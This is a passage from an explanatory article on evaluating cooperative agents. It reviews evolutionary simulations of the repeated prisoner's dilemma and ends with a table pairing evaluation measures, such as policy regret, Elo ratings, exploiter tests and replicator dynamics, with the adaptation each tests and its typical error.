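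Selection may also never settle if new strategies keep appearing. García and van Veelen review early simulations that generated new strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one by Robert Axelrod, strategies could respond to the last three rounds, which allowed 2⁷⁰ possible rules. In populations of 20 players, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered within 50 to 150 generations. A later simulation by David Fogel produced cooperation from a population of defectors, but García and van Veelen consider its runs, of at most 1,000 generations, too short to show whether cooperation would last. Running *CoopEval*'s calculation for longer wouldn't show what happens when new strategies appear, because its list of strategies is fixed.

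### Which measure tests which kind of adaptation

The final table matches each measure to the kind of adaptation it tests.

| Measure | Adaptation tested | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in a fixed pool | Within a match | Payoffs for every pairing | The result changes with the pool and can reward exploiting weak co-players |
| Policy regret | Within a match | How the co-player would have responded to different moves | Holding the co-player's moves fixed turns it into external regret, which favors defection in a social dilemma |
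| Elo-type rating | Within a match | Wins, draws and losses | It counts outscoring a partner as success and hides cycles |
| Deviation rating | Users switching among listed strategies | Payoffs for every combination of strategies | Strategies that earn very different amounts with their own kind can tie |
| Worst-case payoff | Between matches, by a hostile opponent | An exploiter trained to lower the agent's payoff | A weak exploiter makes the agent look safe |
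| Co-player's gain from a best response | Between matches, by a selfish opponent | An exploiter trained to raise its own payoff | A weak exploiter finds too small a gain, and strategies with low payoffs can also score zero |
| Evolutionary stability | Across a population, when newcomers are rare | Payoffs against a list of possible newcomers | The list omits neutral newcomers that let others in |
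| Replicator dynamics or Moran process | Across a population, as shares change | A payoff table, the starting shares and a copying rule | No new strategies appear, and small payoff errors can grow |
| Opponents trained over many generations | Between matches and across a population | Repeated training, plus held-out co-players for the final test | The opponents stop improving or all become alike |
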